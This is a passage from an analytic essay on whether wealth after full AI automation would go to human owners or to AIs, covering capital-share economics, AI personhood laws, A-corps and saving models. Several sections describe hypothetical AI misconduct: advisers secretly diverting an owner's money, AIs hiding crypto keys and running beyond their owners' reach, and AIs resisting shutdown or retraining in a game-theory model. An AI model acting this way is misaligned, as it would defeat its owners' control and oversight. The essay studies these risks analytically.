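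The philosopher Petr Jedlička doubts that people would stay passive for so long. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he criticises the paper and a similar scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh for including only feedback that makes the problem worse, when people also interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back. He draws on the historian Alex Roland's account of military technology, in which inventions create possibilities but people decide whether to pursue them. Jedlička expects that fear of advanced AI could cause a sudden social upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity", before the technology arrives.

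This criticism is weaker against Christiano, who expects popular movements for reform but thinks they will be poorly directed. He also expects some states to slow down sharply and then fall behind economically and militarily. Resistance would have to spread widely enough that the countries taking part didn't lose to the rest. If Jedlička is right about the upheaval, people might keep their share of wealth and influence, but the transition would no longer be peaceful.

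## The view that human owners, not AIs, will hold the wealth

The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also expect most people's share of the world's wealth to collapse, but they expect other people, not AIs, to end up with it. They argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that once machines can replace human labour, nearly everything will eventually belong to those who were richest when that happened, or to their heirs. Among the rich, they expect those who save most and invest for the long run to do best.

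Trammell and Patel start from Thomas Piketty's 2013 book *Capital in the Twenty-first Century*, which argues that the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns, so inequality keeps growing until a war or a spendthrift heir interrupts it. They think Piketty was wrong about the past but is probably right about the future, because AI will remove something that has limited the growth of fortunes.

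### Why accumulation has corrected itself

Capital here means everything productive other than labour, from a barber's scissors to a factory. A hammer is worth little without a worker to use it. As the rich accumulate hammers, each extra one earns less, and workers become more valuable because each has more tools to use.

Trammell and Patel compare this to a desert where a few people own all the oases. Any one owner can gain by digging another. But if they all keep digging until the desert becomes a swamp, water becomes so cheap that the owners earn less than when they started, and everyone else benefits.

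The capital share is the part of total income that goes to owners of capital. It has mostly stayed between 20% and 40% in rich countries. Whether it rises as capital accumulates depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how strongly firms change their mix of machines and workers when the relative cost of the two changes. If wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of machines and firms respond by using 20% more machines per worker, the elasticity is about 2.

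Suppose capital earns 50 dollars for every 100 that workers earn, which gives it a third of total income. If the amount of capital per worker then grows fourfold, firms will use the extra machines only if machines become cheaper relative to workers. With an elasticity of 0.5, their relative price has to fall to a sixteenth of its old level. Capital as a whole then earns 12.50 dollars for every 100 in wages, and its share drops to 11%. With an elasticity of 2, the relative price only has to halve, so capital earns 100 dollars for every 100 in wages and its share rises to 50%.

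In general, if capital per worker grows by a factor *k* and the elasticity *σ* stays constant,

$$\frac{\text{capital income}}{\text{labour income}} = \frac{1}{2}\,k^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}$$

The exponent is negative when the elasticity is below one and positive when it is above one.

| Elasticity of substitution | Capital share at the start | After 4 times the capital per worker | After 100 times | After 10,000 times |
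|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 11% | 0.5% | under 0.01% |
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 33% | 50% | 83% | 98% |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 33% | 67% | 98% | 99.98% |

Wages can rise even as labour's share of income falls. If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is 2 and capital per worker grows a hundredfold, workers' share of income falls from 67% to 17%, but their wages quadruple because total income grows sixteenfold.

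So far, most evidence puts the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour below one. Trammell and Patel cite a 2019 review by Knoblach and colleagues of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that, at least in the United States, capital doesn't easily replace labour. They add that most inventions save labour, which suggests that labour is the scarce input. Rognlie (2016) found that the long-run rise in capital's share of income in large rich countries, after subtracting depreciation, came entirely from housing. Because a house needs few workers to be useful, this rise is poor evidence about whether machines can do without workers.

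### What full automation changes

In a note added in January 2026, Trammell and Patel define full automation as a situation where capital is abundant and machines could produce every good and service, or a close substitute. People might still work, perhaps for high wages, but nothing important would depend on their work. Robots would stay useful as they multiplied, because other robots could build and run them. Capital's share of income would then rise towards one.

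This prediction is about what earns the income, not who owns it. If an AI owned itself and its servers, their earnings would still be income from capital. Trammell and Patel treat AIs as property throughout, so people remain the owners in their account.

If AIs are property, the flow of wealth that Millidge described, from old fortunes to the founders of new firms, also stops. Trammell and Patel expect this to happen "when the entrepreneurs are pieces of capital, owned and passed down". If an AI starts a successful company, the profits go to the AI's owner, who may well be an heir to an old fortune.

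Those profits would be spread very unevenly. The richest 1% of Americans own 54% of the publicly traded shares that households hold, and the poorest half own 1%. The fastest-growing AI companies are often private, so ordinary savers can't invest in them directly. Trammell and Patel expect this to continue and recommend a global, progressive tax on capital. But even if one family owned everything, all wealth would still belong to humans.

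They name four traits that would decide who wins in the long run. The winners would start rich, be patient, invest roughly as the Kelly rule recommends, and be able to commit themselves and their heirs to this behaviour. The Kelly rule maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, which means taking enough risk to grow quickly without going bust.

Only the first trait on Trammell and Patel's list clearly favours people over AIs. The others would apply equally well to AIs that could own property. Trammell and Patel observe that AI agents may find it much easier than people to commit to a policy, though they use this point to predict that human fortunes will last longer. In a later interview with Trammell and the economist Alex Imas, Patel suggested that some people or AIs might value accumulating wealth for its own sake.

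In reply to the essay, Kulveit argued that AIs would probably end up with the capital. He relied on Millidge's argument, treating AIs as the side with better information. Human ownership of AIs partly answers this, since an AI founder's profits belong to its owner, but the answer works only if the owner can tell what the profits are.

### Hiring equally good advisers

The usual argument is that even if AIs are much better investors than any person, people can have AIs invest for them. Scott Alexander describes this idea in Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, where he summarises an essay from the blog No Set Gauge. If everyone has about equally good AI advisers, everyone earns the same return. The economy may grow enormously, but each person keeps roughly the share of wealth they had when the transition began.

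Alexander is discussing rich and poor people, but the argument extends to AIs that own property. In the accounting used earlier, equal advice gives both groups the same return *r*, which then cancels out of the growth gap:

$$G = (c_H - c_A) + (l_H - l_A) + \left(\frac{w_A + a_A}{A} - \frac{w_H + a_H}{H}\right)$$

The subscripts *A* and *H* stand for AIs and humans. The remaining terms are differences in spending, in losses, and in wages and agency rents, which Hanson's four conditions change. Good advisers can therefore stop AIs from getting ahead of humans in wealth through better investing, but not through higher saving.

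In one of Alexander's own examples, everyone receives a basic income of 50,000 dollars a year and investments grow a thousandfold in a year. Someone who invests half of that income has 25 million dollars a year later, while a friend who spends it all has only the next 50,000. This gap could arise even if both had the same adviser.

The advice also has to be very nearly equal if returns are high. Suppose AIs start with 0.1% of all wealth and people earn 95% of the return AIs do, with everything else the same. If AIs earn 5% a year, the gap is a quarter of a percentage point, and AIs need about 2,800 years to reach half of all wealth. If they earn 100% a year, the gap is five points, and it takes about 138 years. Trammell and Patel expect interest rates in a fully automated economy to be many times higher than 5%, so a small handicap that hardly matters today could become important.

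They also qualify the claim that everyone gets the same advice. People get the best advice their budget can buy, and large investors can spend more on it and have access to better deals. An automated trading firm might also profit for a while from private knowledge, though they expect that advantage to fade. These differences would help human owners at first, because an AI with a small fortune has the same disadvantages as any other small investor, but would later help AIs if AIs came to control the largest funds.

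Alexander isn't convinced that shares of wealth would stay fixed even among people. He thinks democratic governments would quite likely tax the largest fortunes, and he also considers that AI might kill everyone or make property meaningless.

### Copying a rival's strategy

Greenblatt relied on the idea that people with aligned AIs can copy an unaligned AI's strategies. This idea covers not only investment but also other ways of gaining influence. Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, states it in terms of flexible influence, which its holder can later use, much like money, for whatever they turn out to want.

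The name "strategy-stealing" comes from a proof in game theory. In games where an extra move can never hurt, the second player can't have a guaranteed way to win, because the first player could make any opening move and then use the same method. Competition with AIs has no such guarantee, since people might be unable to carry out a strategy that would work for someone else.

The assumption therefore holds only if people can get, at little extra cost, AIs that are loyal to them and as capable as their rivals' AIs, and then use them to preserve their position. Wei Dai, another writer on AI alignment, doubted that these requirements are compatible. An AI that defers to its user will do so even when the user is mistaken, and users commonly fail to understand a complicated strategy well enough to copy it. An AI with no user to defer to doesn't have this problem.

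Christiano replied that an AI can defer to its user without following the user's business ideas. A user could tell an AI to make money and keep the user in control of it. The AI could then use everything that rival AIs know about which assets will be valuable, even if its user couldn't follow the details. This works if the AI understands what the user would want on reflection. Wei Dai and others found "what the user would want on reflection" hard to define, since a person's considered wishes may differ from what they are asking for now.

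Christiano also conceded that people might give their resources to an unaligned AI because it "seemed like a good idea at the time". An owner who did this would lose a share of wealth without being outcompeted. Christiano presented the assumption as a premise for arguments about whether an alignment method would turn out well, and Wei Dai suggested that it was better understood as a goal to work towards. Neither description is a forecast that people will keep their share.

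### Saving now to own AI labour later

If future wealth depends on what people own when AI arrives, they have a reason to start saving before then. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models this race to save. In the model, households work and save as usual until AI arrives, at a date nobody knows in advance. AI then replaces all human labour, and productivity growth jumps from 1.8% to 30% a year.

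The total amount of labour stays the same, but AIs now do it, and each household receives the earnings from some of them. The household's allotment depends on its wealth at the moment of arrival. A parameter, *λ*, determines how strongly:

$$\text{share of AI labour} \propto (\text{wealth})^{\lambda}$$

If *λ* is zero, every household gets the same amount of AI labour. If *λ* is one, a household with twice the wealth gets twice as much, and if *λ* is two, it gets four times as much. The allotment is permanent, so a dollar saved before AI arrives earns interest and also buys a larger claim on all future wages.

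Maresca uses forecasts of the arrival date from the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra and the forecasting site Metaculus. When wealth has no effect on the allotment, the one-year interest rate starts at about 3%. When the allotment is proportional to wealth, the rate starts at 9.85% with Cotra's forecasts and 16.34% with Metaculus's. Fiercer competition adds relatively little, with the Metaculus figure reaching 18.51% when *λ* is 4.

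The effect on saving is even larger. Households begin by saving about 80% of everything the economy produces. Without the race, they would run down their capital for the first 5 to 12 years because they expect to be much richer later. But all households start with the same wealth and save the same amount, so each ends up with the same allotment it would have had anyway. Maresca compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, because everyone would be better off if they could agree to save less.

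Maresca calls the savings rates extreme and expects real-world obstacles to reduce them. The forecasts also come from people who follow AI closely, and most households probably don't plan their spending around such forecasts. The fixed supply of AI labour is another reason for caution, because having slightly less wealth at the transition would probably matter less if people could build more AI workers afterwards.

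The model can't show whether people would keep their wealth from passing to AIs, because it assumes that all AI labour belongs to households. It does show that people's saving habits could change a lot in response to AI. A forecast that compares patient AIs with people who save as they do today may therefore exaggerate the gap, at least for people who have something to save.

### Whether capital can keep growing

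In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht accepts that AI could raise capital's share of income but doubts that it would reach 100%. He argues that firms pay less for each extra machine as machines become more common. Savers keep adding machines only while the return covers depreciation plus a reward for waiting, which he puts at 3–5% a year. When the return falls to that minimum, capital stops growing, and so does its share.

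An elasticity above one is not enough by itself to make workers' share disappear, as the example with an elasticity of 2 shows. Suppose machines at first return 15% a year before depreciation, and savers need 10%. By the time capital per worker has grown fourfold, the return has fallen to 10% and accumulation stops, with the capital share at 50%. The return never falls below 5%, however many machines there are, so only savers who needed less than that would keep accumulating forever.

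Albrecht argues that AI raises the minimum return that machines must earn. Rapid progress makes it easier to replace workers, but it also makes last year's machines obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value each year and savers want another 3%, machines must return 33% a year, no matter how many already exist. A shortage of land or energy could end the process. He thinks the capital share might settle at 70% or 80% instead.

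A 33% return is high by today's standards, but it might not be high for machines that can build copies of themselves. A robot factory that could double its own size every year would easily exceed that. Trammell and Patel also expect depreciation to rise, and cite the same 30% figure for AI chips, but they think returns will rise much more. They agree that natural resources would eventually become the limiting factor. Most income would then go to whoever owned the land and energy, and those owners could still be people.

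Albrecht also says that if machines were perfect substitutes for workers, labour would become worthless however much capital there was. That is too strong, because a worker who can do the job of one robot can charge about what the robot costs to rent. Labour's share of income therefore approaches zero only as robots multiply. The wage could still be too low to live on if robots became very cheap.

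His objection matters more to how wealth is divided between rich and poor than to how it is divided between people and AIs. If the capital share stopped at 70%, the other 30% would go to human workers as wages. People would then have an income that didn't depend on owning anything, which would make their position safer than Trammell and Patel suppose.

### Whether people would control their investments

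Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, thinks Albrecht's analysis misses the point, because Albrecht considers how easily capital replaces labour in a world where it has already done so. He agrees that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their premises, but says several of those premises are unstated and unlikely to be true. People would have to remain the main owners of capital and make sensible investment decisions in a world where AIs are far more intelligent. Everyone would also have to go on respecting private property at any scale, even when someone claims to own a galaxy.

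Mowshowitz finds it odd that Trammell and Patel discuss charitable trusts, but not AIs, as a growing class of owner. He expects AIs instructed to seek the best returns to get them, so he thinks AIs will end up with all capital if they can own it. He adds that denying AIs property would make it hard for them to do business.

The second point is weaker than the first, since employees make purchases and sign contracts every day using their employers' money. The argument about advisers also answers part of the first point, because an AI that invests for a person can pursue the same returns as one that invests for itself. Trammell and Patel say they only want to explore what would follow if Piketty's account of inequality applied to a world with advanced AI.

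But to earn equal returns, the owner has to rely on the AI's judgment. An owner who insists on understanding every investment will miss opportunities that a rival AI would take. Approving everything avoids that problem, but the owner may then not notice if the adviser starts using the money for its own purposes, as could happen to the investors in *What failure looks like*. Other AIs could audit the adviser, provided they were loyal themselves.

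Mowshowitz expects people to lose this kind of control by default. If they kept both it and democratic government, he thinks they would vote to redistribute the largest fortunes. He therefore thinks a stable world where human dynasties own everything is unlikely, unless a small group kept control of the AIs for itself.

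## Whether AIs can own anything

Mowshowitz expects AIs to end up with all capital if they can own it. If they can't, every dollar an AI earns belongs to somebody else, and the AI share of wealth stays at zero no matter how patient or productive AIs become. The views described so far first diverge on this question. Hanson and Barnett picture AIs that own property, while Trammell and Patel treat AIs as property. Kulveit thinks control of assets may matter more than formal ownership.

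### The law in 2026

Under current American law, AI systems have no legal rights or duties, however capable they are. Salib and Goldstein explain in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) that an AI is the property of whoever creates it, like other software. The owner may copy, alter, restrict or delete it. An AI can't make an enforceable contract, so its customers can refuse to pay. If they do pay, the owner can take the money and break any promise to share it with the AI.

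No country appears to recognise an AI as an owner in its own right. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested a class of "electronic persons" that could be liable for harm, but the idea did not become law.

An owner doesn't have to be human or conscious. Nearly every legal system lets corporations hold property, make contracts and sue. A legislature could give AIs the same rights without deciding whether they have feelings.

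Four American states have passed laws against AI personhood, the legal status that allows an entity to hold rights and duties. Idaho was first, in 2022, followed by North Dakota in April 2023 and Utah in 2024. According to *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026), the sponsor of Idaho's bill warned of orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots. In April 2026, Tennessee excluded AI, software and "any type of machine" from the meaning of "person" in its legal code. The bill passed 93 to 2 in the House and 26 to 6 in the Senate, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy.

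Utah forbids government entities to grant or recognise legal personhood in AI. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Utah HB 249 (Utah Legal Personhood Amendments)* reproduces the law's definition of legal personhood, which covers the rights of individuals and of "a person other than an individual", so the ban seems to rule out the limited rights of a corporation as well as the fuller rights of a human being. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which seeks legal rights for animals, has challenged the law, arguing that it violates the separation of powers. The case was pending in June, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). A win for the group would remove an obstacle to AI ownership in Utah but wouldn't by itself make any AI an owner.

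Oklahoma's House passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, but it did not become law that session. HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsor plans to bring back some of his ideas in future versions.

Bills in Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin would expressly stop AIs from owning property or holding corporate office, as AI Frontiers' *It’s Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* reports. The Ohio bill's sponsor wants courts to be able to say that a human did wrong, "not some machine that somebody hid behind".

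*Can AI be conscious in Ohio* replies that courts can already hold several parties responsible for one harm, and that lawmakers should avoid lasting decisions about personhood for now. But it accepts that personhood could make AI less safe by letting AI systems legally accumulate resources and power. None of these bills and laws has an expiry date, though a later legislature could repeal any of them.

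### Companies that software runs

A ban on AI personhood stops an AI from owning things itself, but not necessarily from running a company that owns them. Wyoming and Tennessee already recognise decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), whose members govern them partly or wholly through software, usually on a blockchain. Wyoming can treat a DAO as a limited liability company. Tennessee lets an organisation governed by software register as a legal person, even though it denies that software itself can be one.

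The DAO owns its assets, and its members own the DAO. An AI that controlled most of the votes could still decide how to spend the money.

An AI could also control property through an ordinary company. The directors of a Delaware corporation must be natural persons, so an AI can't sit on the board, but the board could follow an AI's advice on every decision. LLCs are more flexible and less transparent. Delaware and Wyoming let people form one without naming its owners in the founding document, and federal rules on reporting a company's owners now exempt companies created in the United States. Someone could leave an AI in charge of an LLC without its customers or suppliers knowing.

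A company with no human members is a harder case. *How to Count AIs* cites the legal scholar Shawn Bayern, who argues that software can control a legal entity through private agreements. In his best-known version, a person forms an LLC, binds it by contract to follow a program's decisions, and then withdraws. No human would then be entitled to the profits. But LLC statutes commonly require a company to dissolve if it goes too long without members, and a court might reject an arrangement designed to avoid that rule.

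### Who can take the money back

Legal title is a claim that courts will enforce, whereas practical control is the ability to spend. A company that gives an AI a budget for supplies keeps both, because it can cancel the budget at any time. The AI therefore has no wealth of its own, even if it handles millions of dollars. If it secretly spends part of the budget on its own goals, it has some practical control until the company notices. A bank can then freeze the account, and a court can order recipients to return what they received.

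Cryptocurrency makes it harder for an AI's owner to recover money the AI controls. Whoever knows a wallet's private key, a long secret number, can move the money in it, and no bank can reverse the transfer. If the AI had the only copy of the key, its owner could have a valid legal claim to the money but no easy way to enforce it. The owner would still control the computers the AI runs on and might find the key there. Switching the AI off would stop it from spending the money, but could also leave nobody able to access it. To keep secure control of a wallet, an AI would also need to run somewhere its owner couldn't reach.

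In July 2024, the investor Marc Andreessen sent $50,000 in bitcoin to Truth Terminal, a chatbot created by Andy Ayrey. Under the rule that Salib and Goldstein describe, Truth Terminal couldn't own the money, though news stories often described it as the bot's. As the bot's owner, Ayrey could lawfully take the money for himself unless the terms of the gift prevented this. Andreessen normally couldn't legally reclaim a completed gift.

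If Ayrey let the bot spend the money as it chose, even when he disagreed, the money would count as AI-owned wealth in practice, but only for as long as he kept letting the bot decide.

### Why the lack of rights could lead to conflict

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, think leaving AIs without property is dangerous. They consider AIs of roughly human ability whose goals differ from their owners' goals. The owner of such an AI has a reason to shut it down or retrain it, because it wastes resources on things the owner doesn't want. The AI has a reason to prevent this, since it can't achieve its goals if it is shut down or given different ones.

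Humans and AIs can be modeled as the two players in a game. Each can leave the other alone or attack, which means trying to disempower the other permanently. For humans, shutting down or retraining the AIs counts as an attack.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | AIs 1,000, humans 1,000 | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs leave humans alone | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | AIs 3,000, humans 3,000 |

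Humans and AIs face a prisoner's dilemma. If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If humans leave them alone, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Attacking is better for the AIs in both cases, and the same is true for humans. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although peace would have given each of them 3,000.

The exact numbers are only illustrative, but their order matters. Salib and Goldstein assume that a successful attacker gains more than it loses, and that attacking is better than having to defend. If attackers lost more, both sides might prefer peace even without a change in the law.

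Threatening to punish AIs wouldn't help, because an AI that expects its owner to shut it down anyway has little more to lose. Salib and Goldstein also consider giving AIs a right not to be deleted or forcibly given new goals, while still letting owners make them work. In their example, an AI that obeys then gets a payoff of 1,500 and its owner gets 3,500. This is better for the AI than fighting an owner who exploits it, and better for the owner than leaving the AI alone.

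But this peace is fragile. Suppose attacking involves slightly greater losses, so that a one-sided attack yields 3,999 instead of 5,000. An AI needs more than 1,000 to prefer obedience to fighting. That leaves the owner with less than 2,999, but the owner can get 3,000 by leaving the AI alone, so no division of the 3,999 satisfies both. Owners could also repeal the right later, and AIs would know this.

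### How trade changes the game

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue people who wrong them. They don't expect humans and AIs to sign a treaty promising not to attack each other, because a successful attack might leave no court to enforce it. But courts could enforce small deals, such as one in which an AI designs a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it likes.

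Suppose a seller values some goods at 1 and a buyer values them at 6. If they trade at a price of 3, each ends up with 3. Without an enforceable contract, the buyer's best move would be to take the goods without paying, so the seller keeps them and each side gets only 1. If a court will make whoever breaks the deal pay damages, both do better by keeping it.

Three units per deal is tiny compared with the 5,000 from a successful attack. But an attack happens once and ends all trade, while deals can continue. After 1,667 deals, each side has gained 5,001. If both expect to trade for at least that long, the game becomes:

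| | Humans attack | Humans keep trading |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | AIs 1,000, humans 1,000 | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs keep trading | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

In this model, contract rights make trading the best response to a partner who trades. But attacking is still the best response to a partner who attacks, so peace also requires each side to expect it from the other.

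The model also counts gains in the distant future as fully as gains today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting would generally mean only that more deals were needed, but this is true only up to a point. If a gain loses a fraction *d* of its value with each round of waiting, then trading forever is worth

$$3 + 3(1-d) + 3(1-d)^2 + \dots = \frac{3}{d}$$

This exceeds 5,000 only if *d* is below 0.06%. With one deal a day, trading is more profitable than attacking if each side values a gain a year from now at about 80% or more of the same gain today. With one deal a month, each side must value it at over 99%. The risk that trade will end has the same effect as impatience, so a 0.1% chance in every round that AIs will stop needing people would make attacking more profitable.

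People must therefore still have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein think people could, even if AIs became better than them at every task, because an AI's time might be too valuable to spend on some tasks. They limit the argument to moderately powerful AIs, since a system that could reliably overpower humanity might not need to trade.

They also cite evidence from human conflicts. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less violence between the two groups today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. These results support the general idea that commerce discourages violence, but neither side in these conflicts could copy itself or become vastly more capable than the other within a few years.

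If Salib and Goldstein are right, people would make themselves safer partly by letting AIs become rich. The payoffs they use measure how far each side achieves its goals, but suppose they measured wealth. If humans began with 5,000 and AIs with nothing, and both saved all their gains from trade, then after 1,667 deals humans would have twice as much as at the start and AIs would own a third of the total. The AIs' share would approach half as the deals continued.

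### Companies for AIs

Salib and Goldstein developed a related idea with the law professor Yonathan Arbel in *How to Count AIs*. The immediate problem they address is that AIs can copy themselves, merge and vanish, so after an accident it may be impossible to say which AI was responsible. They propose the A-corp, the company mentioned earlier that humans would own and AIs would run.

A person would register a company, disclose their ownership and give an AI manager a secret digital key. With the key, the AI could spend the company's money, sign contracts and settle lawsuits. It could also issue limited permissions to other AIs, letting one inspect a computer network, for example, and another spend up to 100 dollars. Banks and customers would check these credentials before dealing with an AI. The AIs would sign every action with the key or a permission, so investigators could trace it back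 to the company and its owners.

The company's property would also give AIs a reason to obey the law. Almost any goal requires computing power and money, so an AI that lost its company's assets in a lawsuit would achieve less. For the same reason, the manager would want to share power only with AIs that had the same goals. An A-corp that let in AIs with different goals would tend to waste its money and eventually fail. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib expect each surviving A-corp to behave like a single agent that has stable goals and that courts could punish and reward.

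Fines deter an AI only if the company's money would otherwise have served the AI's goals. A-corps therefore work best when owners let AIs keep some of the money, as in the salary arrangement described earlier. A-corps run this way also increase AI-owned wealth.

The existing state bans might not prevent this arrangement, because the company would be the legal person and the AI would only manage it. Ohio's bill probably would, since it bars AIs from decision-making roles in companies.

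### Whether A-corps would speed up disempowerment

An obvious objection to A-corps is that successful ones would accumulate resources until AIs controlled much of the economy. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib respond that the gains from automation have to go to someone, and without A-corps they may well go to a few AI companies. They are not sure that losing power to A-corps would be worse than losing it to other AI systems.

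They also think governments could share out the gains. Taxes on A-corps might discourage work less than taxes on people do, because an AI may have no use for leisure. The tax revenue could go to workers who lost their jobs or fund a universal basic income. Voters could keep AIs out of critical sectors, or allow an A-corp to grow only if it had a good record.

Taxing A-corps would help with inequality among people, since their assets are easier to tax than money in a hidden wallet. It would do less about the fear in *Gradual Disempowerment* that governments will stop responding to voters they no longer need, because a government that drew most of its revenue from A-corps would have a reason to protect them. The proposed safeguards work only if people keep political power while AIs gain economic power.

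Arbel, Goldstein and Salib also consider an AI that behaves well until it is rich enough to rebel. They reply that A-corps would make its growing wealth visible, so courts could seize it, and that other A-corps would want to protect the legal order they profited from. (Assadi makes a similar argument about why AIs would respect human property.)

### What would settle the matter

The clearest way to settle whether AIs can own anything would be a statute that let an AI hold property its creator could not take back. A law that only allowed AIs to manage companies wouldn't be enough. An ownership statute in one state might make a large difference, because American courts generally use the law of the state that created a corporation to decide whether it exists and what it may do. Other states could still restrict what the corporation did within their borders.

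A court could reach a similar result without a new statute by ruling that an owner had to honour a promise to let an AI keep its earnings. It would have to decide who could sue, since the AI couldn't do so in its own name. A person could hold the money in trust and sue on the AI's behalf, but American trust law usually requires a beneficiary that can hold property, with narrow exceptions such as trusts for pets. A ruling in the AI's favour would be harder to reach in the four states with bans.

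AIs could come to own wealth in practice before the law recognizes it. A person can let an AI spend money freely, or an AI can hide a wallet, without any change in the law. A few such cases would show only that AI-owned wealth can exist. Large holdings would be stronger evidence of AI ownership if AIs kept them for years and spent them on goals the AIs' owners didn't share, even after those owners had tried to recover the money.

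## Whether AIs would save more than people

Patience is the first of Hanson's conditions. If an AI can keep property, patience would lead it to spend less of that property.

### How patience turns into wealth

A person's rate of time preference, written *ρ*, is the yearly rate at which they discount a benefit because it comes later. At 3%, a benefit next year counts about 97% as much as the same benefit today. Saving also depends on *θ*, which measures how quickly extra spending loses its value as someone gets richer. When *θ* is 1, utility is logarithmic, and a 1% rise in spending is worth the same to a poor person as to a billionaire.

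Epper, Fehr and colleagues (2020), in *Time Discounting and Wealth Inequality*, start from the standard model of saving, in which people choose the spending plan that gives them the most discounted utility over their lives. If assets earn *r*, spending under the best plan grows each year at the rate

$$\frac{r-\rho}{\theta}$$

If a saver lives forever and has no wages, their wealth has to grow at the same rate as their spending. Otherwise they would either run out of money or pile up money they never used. With logarithmic utility, that rate is *r* − *ρ*. Their assets earn *r*, so they must spend a fraction *ρ* of their wealth each year.

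If AIs and people both save like this and earn the same return, the growth gap is simply the difference between their rates of time preference. Suppose the rate is 0.5% for AIs and 3% for people, and AIs start with 1% of all wealth. The gap is 2.5 percentage points a year, and AIs reach half of all wealth after

$$T = \frac{\ln 99}{0.025} \approx 184 \text{ years.}$$

The rate of return doesn't affect this date, but it determines how well people live in the meantime. At a 5% return, human wealth grows by 2% a year and is about 40 times as large by the time AIs own half of all wealth. At a 2% return, human wealth shrinks by 1% a year, to about a sixth of its starting value by the same date.

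The gap can be much wider if *θ* also differs. Suppose AIs keep logarithmic utility, people have a *θ* of 2, a common assumption for households, and assets return 30% a year. People who expect to be far richer soon have less reason to save, so they spend 16.5% of their wealth each year and it grows by 13.5%. The AIs' wealth grows by 29.5%, so their share of all wealth rises from 1% to half in 29 years. The difference in patience has little effect, since the AIs would still need only 34 years if they discounted at 3% as people do.

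An AI that valued its thousandth server as much as its first would have a *θ* of zero and would save everything as long as the return exceeded its rate of time preference. Hanson's condition is a little too narrow, because in a fast-growing economy a continuing desire for more resources could matter more than patience.

### Ramsey's thrifty and improvident families

Frank Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, worked out the long-run effect of differences in patience. He imagined families that live forever, each discounting the future at its own constant rate. The amount of labour is fixed, so the interest rate falls as capital builds up. Every family needs some minimum income to survive, and a finite income would give it all the enjoyment it could ever have, a state Ramsey called bliss.

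A family saves while the interest rate is above the rate at which it discounts the future, and runs down its wealth and then borrows while the interest rate is below that rate. The economy can reach equilibrium only once every family has stopped doing either. Ramsey concluded that society would divide into two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level".

Economists call a sharper version of this claim Ramsey's conjecture. Becker proved it in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium* (1980). His households also live forever and have different constant rates of time preference, but they never reach bliss and can't borrow against future wages. In the steady state, the most patient household owns all the capital, and the others live on their wages. The most patient household keeps saving until the return on capital falls to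 its own rate of time preference, which is too low for the other households to find saving worthwhile.

Becker's proof concerns the steady state. Mitra and Sorger's *On Ramsey's conjecture* shows that in a similar one-good economy, the most patient household comes to own everything in a finite time.

With the rates in the example, saving by AIs would push the return down to 0.5%. People without wages would then run down their wealth by 2.5% a year until almost nothing remained. The impatient households in Becker's model still earn wages, but people might not if AIs did all the work. If the return instead stayed at 5%, people would become 40 times richer even as their share of wealth fell. Which case is more realistic depends on whether the return on capital holds steady as capital accumulates, and Albrecht disagrees with Trammell and Patel about this.

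The conclusion also depends on families living forever. Ramsey considered a second case, in which people die and don't care about their heirs. They save when young and spend everything before they die, so equally patient people together hold a constant amount of capital. Patient people are richer than impatient ones, but no fortune grows without limit. Real families fall between the two cases, because some leave large estates and many leave little. An AI that didn't have to retire or die would be closer to Ramsey's immortal families.

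The most patient agents may also fail to end up with all the capital if new agents keep arriving. Bouché and Pakhnin's *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation* models new agents who live forever but start with nothing. In some cases the most patient agents still end up with all the capital, but in others less patient agents keep some. New workers make capital scarcer, which can keep returns high enough for less patient agents to continue saving. A steady supply of new AIs without assets might help human savers in the same way.

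### What markets select for

Patient traders can still lose their wealth if their beliefs are wrong enough. In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, Blume and Easley (2006) found that if people can trade claims on every possible event, and total output stays within fixed limits, then which traders keep any wealth in the long run depends only on how patient they are and how accurate their beliefs are. A trader with wrong beliefs pays too much for claims on unlikely events and sells claims on likely events too cheaply, so over time wealth moves to traders who forecast better.

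When the same kind of uncertain event keeps recurring, each trader's prospects depend on

$$-\rho - I, \qquad I = \sum_s p_s \ln\frac{p_s}{q_s}$$

*p* is the true probability of each outcome, *q* is the probability the trader assigns to it, and the sum is the yearly loss from being wrong. Any trader whose total is below the highest eventually loses their whole share.

Suppose AIs have the patience advantage of 2.5 points a year from the earlier example, and the only uncertainty is one toss of a fair coin each year. If people know the coin is fair but the AIs believe heads has a 61% chance, that mistake cancels the AIs' advantage. With 250 tosses a year, about one for each trading day, believing that heads has a 50.7% chance is enough to cancel it. A patient AI could therefore lose to people if it forecast slightly worse than they did, but if both sides had equally good advisers, only patience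 would matter.

Attitudes to risk don't affect survival in these economies because output stays within limits. In a growing economy, *θ* matters too, as it did in the example with a 30% return.

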